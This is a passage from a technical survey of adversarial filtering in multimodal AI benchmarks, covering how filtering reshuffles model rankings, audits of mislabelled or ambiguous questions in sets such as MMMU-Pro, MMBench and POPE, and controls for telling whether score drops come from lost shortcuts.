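Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a filter keeps only the 20 that A gets wrong. Model B answers only 60 of the original questions correctly, including those 20. On the filtered test, B scores 100% and A scores 0%, although A does better on the full test. Bowman and Dahl warn that developers could exploit this, for instance by training a model on data that the filter model never saw.

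Phang and colleagues expect some reshuffling of model rankings, since a few questions can change the order when all models score between 35% and 45%. They also argue that disputed questions can be useful if the scoring takes the disagreement into account. Filtering with several models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it wouldn't resolve the disputed answers, which they found with every filter.

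Easy tests also make improvements harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl note that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They therefore want harder or larger benchmarks with more carefully checked answers, but would still accept occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests.

*MMGist* is evidence that filtering can leave model rankings largely unchanged. The rankings before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.98, and the top three models kept their places. Its filters removed questions that several models found easy, rather than every question that one model got right. Among the five models used to screen the questions without images, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places but Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two, so being used for screening did not consistently lower a model's rank.

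A high rank correlation is a weak test of fairness, though. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) points out that even a random selection of questions can preserve the ranking when the models differ widely in ability. In *MMGist*, the original scores ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%. Some close comparisons changed after filtering. GPT-5 scored 70.0% and Qwen3.6-35B 69.6% before filtering, but they scored 49.8% and 54.1% afterwards.

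Bowman and Dahl's objection is strongest when the filter model sees the whole question, as the adversary models did in CineMME. If the filter model never sees the image, a correct answer doesn't show that it has the visual skill the question tests. Blind filtering is therefore less likely to remove questions about visual skills the model already has, although it can still remove questions the model guesses correctly.

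### How many hard questions are faulty?

Several audits have searched for faulty questions by looking at those that models get wrong.

| Questions searched | Chosen for checking | Judged faulty | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, 1,500 | 134 on which all readable answers agree on the same wrong option | Not checked | – |
| MMMU-Pro, 1,730 | 855 that 27 small models all got wrong | 420 | GPT-5.2 |
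| MMBench, 4,329 in *DatBench*'s copy | 152 that 27 small models all got wrong | 107 | GPT-5.2 |
| The 18 benchmarks in *MMGist*, 23,250 | 695 that 12 models all got wrong | 193 | People |

*DatBench* flagged 24.3% of the questions in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.2 classified 256 of them as incorrectly labelled, 331 as ambiguous and 74 as having images too low in resolution. Some questions fell into more than one category. No person confirmed these classifications, and *DatBench* deliberately discarded doubtful cases.

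GPT-5.2 may also have judged the MMMU-Pro questions without their options. *DatBench* turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones wherever it could, and MMMU-Pro isn't on its list of exceptions. If 27 models had guessed independently among the original options, the share of questions that all of them failed would have been only 2–3%, but it was 49%. Even allowing for shared mistakes, this suggests that the models didn't see the options. Many questions are ambiguous without them, so 24.3% is probably too high an estimate for the multiple-choice version.

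People checked the questions that every model in *MMGist* got wrong and found faults in 27.8% of them. Most of the rest were presumably just hard.

The audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) found a much higher rate of wrong labels. It examined 837 items that nearly all models had answered against the label and judged 722 of the labels wrong, compared with 6 of 218 for randomly chosen items. One of its sources is POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph. The audit estimates that nearly one in ten POPE questions has a wrong or ambiguous label, for example because a dining table is hidden under plates. Models rarely all fail such a simple question unless something is wrong with it, but they can all fail a college exam question because it is difficult.

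Filtering concentrates these faults. In their last step, Yuan and colleagues found 1,569 faulty questions, which made up 6.7% of the original collection but 17.8% of the questions left after the first two steps. Without that last check, these faults would have stayed in the filtered benchmark.

The 134 suspicious questions in the MMStar audit make up 8.9% of the benchmark. They are most common in fine-grained perception, at 14.4%, and least common in mathematics and reasoning. The researchers call them candidates because models that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer.

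Audits of failed questions show where errors are likely to be, but not how common they are overall. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about documents, checked questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and states that the overall error rate remains unmeasured. Measuring it would require checking a random sample or, as the LVBench annotators did, every question.

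### Controls that separate the explanations

Four controls can help to show whether a drop comes from lost shortcuts.

| Control | Other explanation it tests | Result that would favour lost shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the same number of questions at random | The test became smaller or its mix of questions changed | Targeted removal has a larger effect |
| Test models that had no part in building the benchmark | The questions were chosen against particular models | The outside models also lose points |
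| Have people answer both versions | The new questions are faulty or harder for everyone | Human scores barely change |
| Run both versions with and without the images | The task became harder in general | The blind score falls further |

Random removal is most informative when it keeps the same mix of question types, as it did in one of the checks on VSI-Bench, but even then it doesn't match difficulty. A stricter version would remove questions that are as easy with the image as the shortcut questions are, but hard to answer without it.

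Outside models should have a different base model from the filter, since models built on the same base share many mistakes. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues point to InternVL3-9B, whose language model is not from the Qwen family. The gap between its scores with and without visual input also widened, but only about half as much as the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video's.

Human scores are more useful for finding faulty questions than for finding difficulty that affects only models. People can easily read a photographed question, so a stable human score wouldn't show that the photograph was harmless to a model. Human scores are also a poor comparison for group accuracy, because people make fewer ordinary slips and lose less under its all-or-nothing rule.

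A larger fall in the blind score, like that of the fine-tuned model on VSI-Bench, is the most direct sign that shortcuts are gone. However, if the same blind model was used to select the questions, its score will fall automatically. Its score is also weak evidence about the questions if it did not start clearly above chance or if the model refuses to answer.

Visual7W provides some of the best evidence, because the network's score fell more when the question or the image was hidden than when it had the full input. After correction for chance, its score with the full input fell by 0.10 on the new version, while people's scores fell by only 0.03. If the human drop reflects difficulty that the new version added for everyone, at most about 0.07 of the network's drop comes from lost shortcuts. But Chao and colleagues retrained the network on the new questions, so it could learn to use the image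 better. The score of a model without that training might have fallen more.

The evidence that lost shortcuts explain CineMME's much larger drop of 0.56 is weaker, because there are no human or blind scores for the initial questions. Testing people and an outside model on a few hundred questions before and after the rewriting would show how much of the drop comes from selection or faulty distractors.
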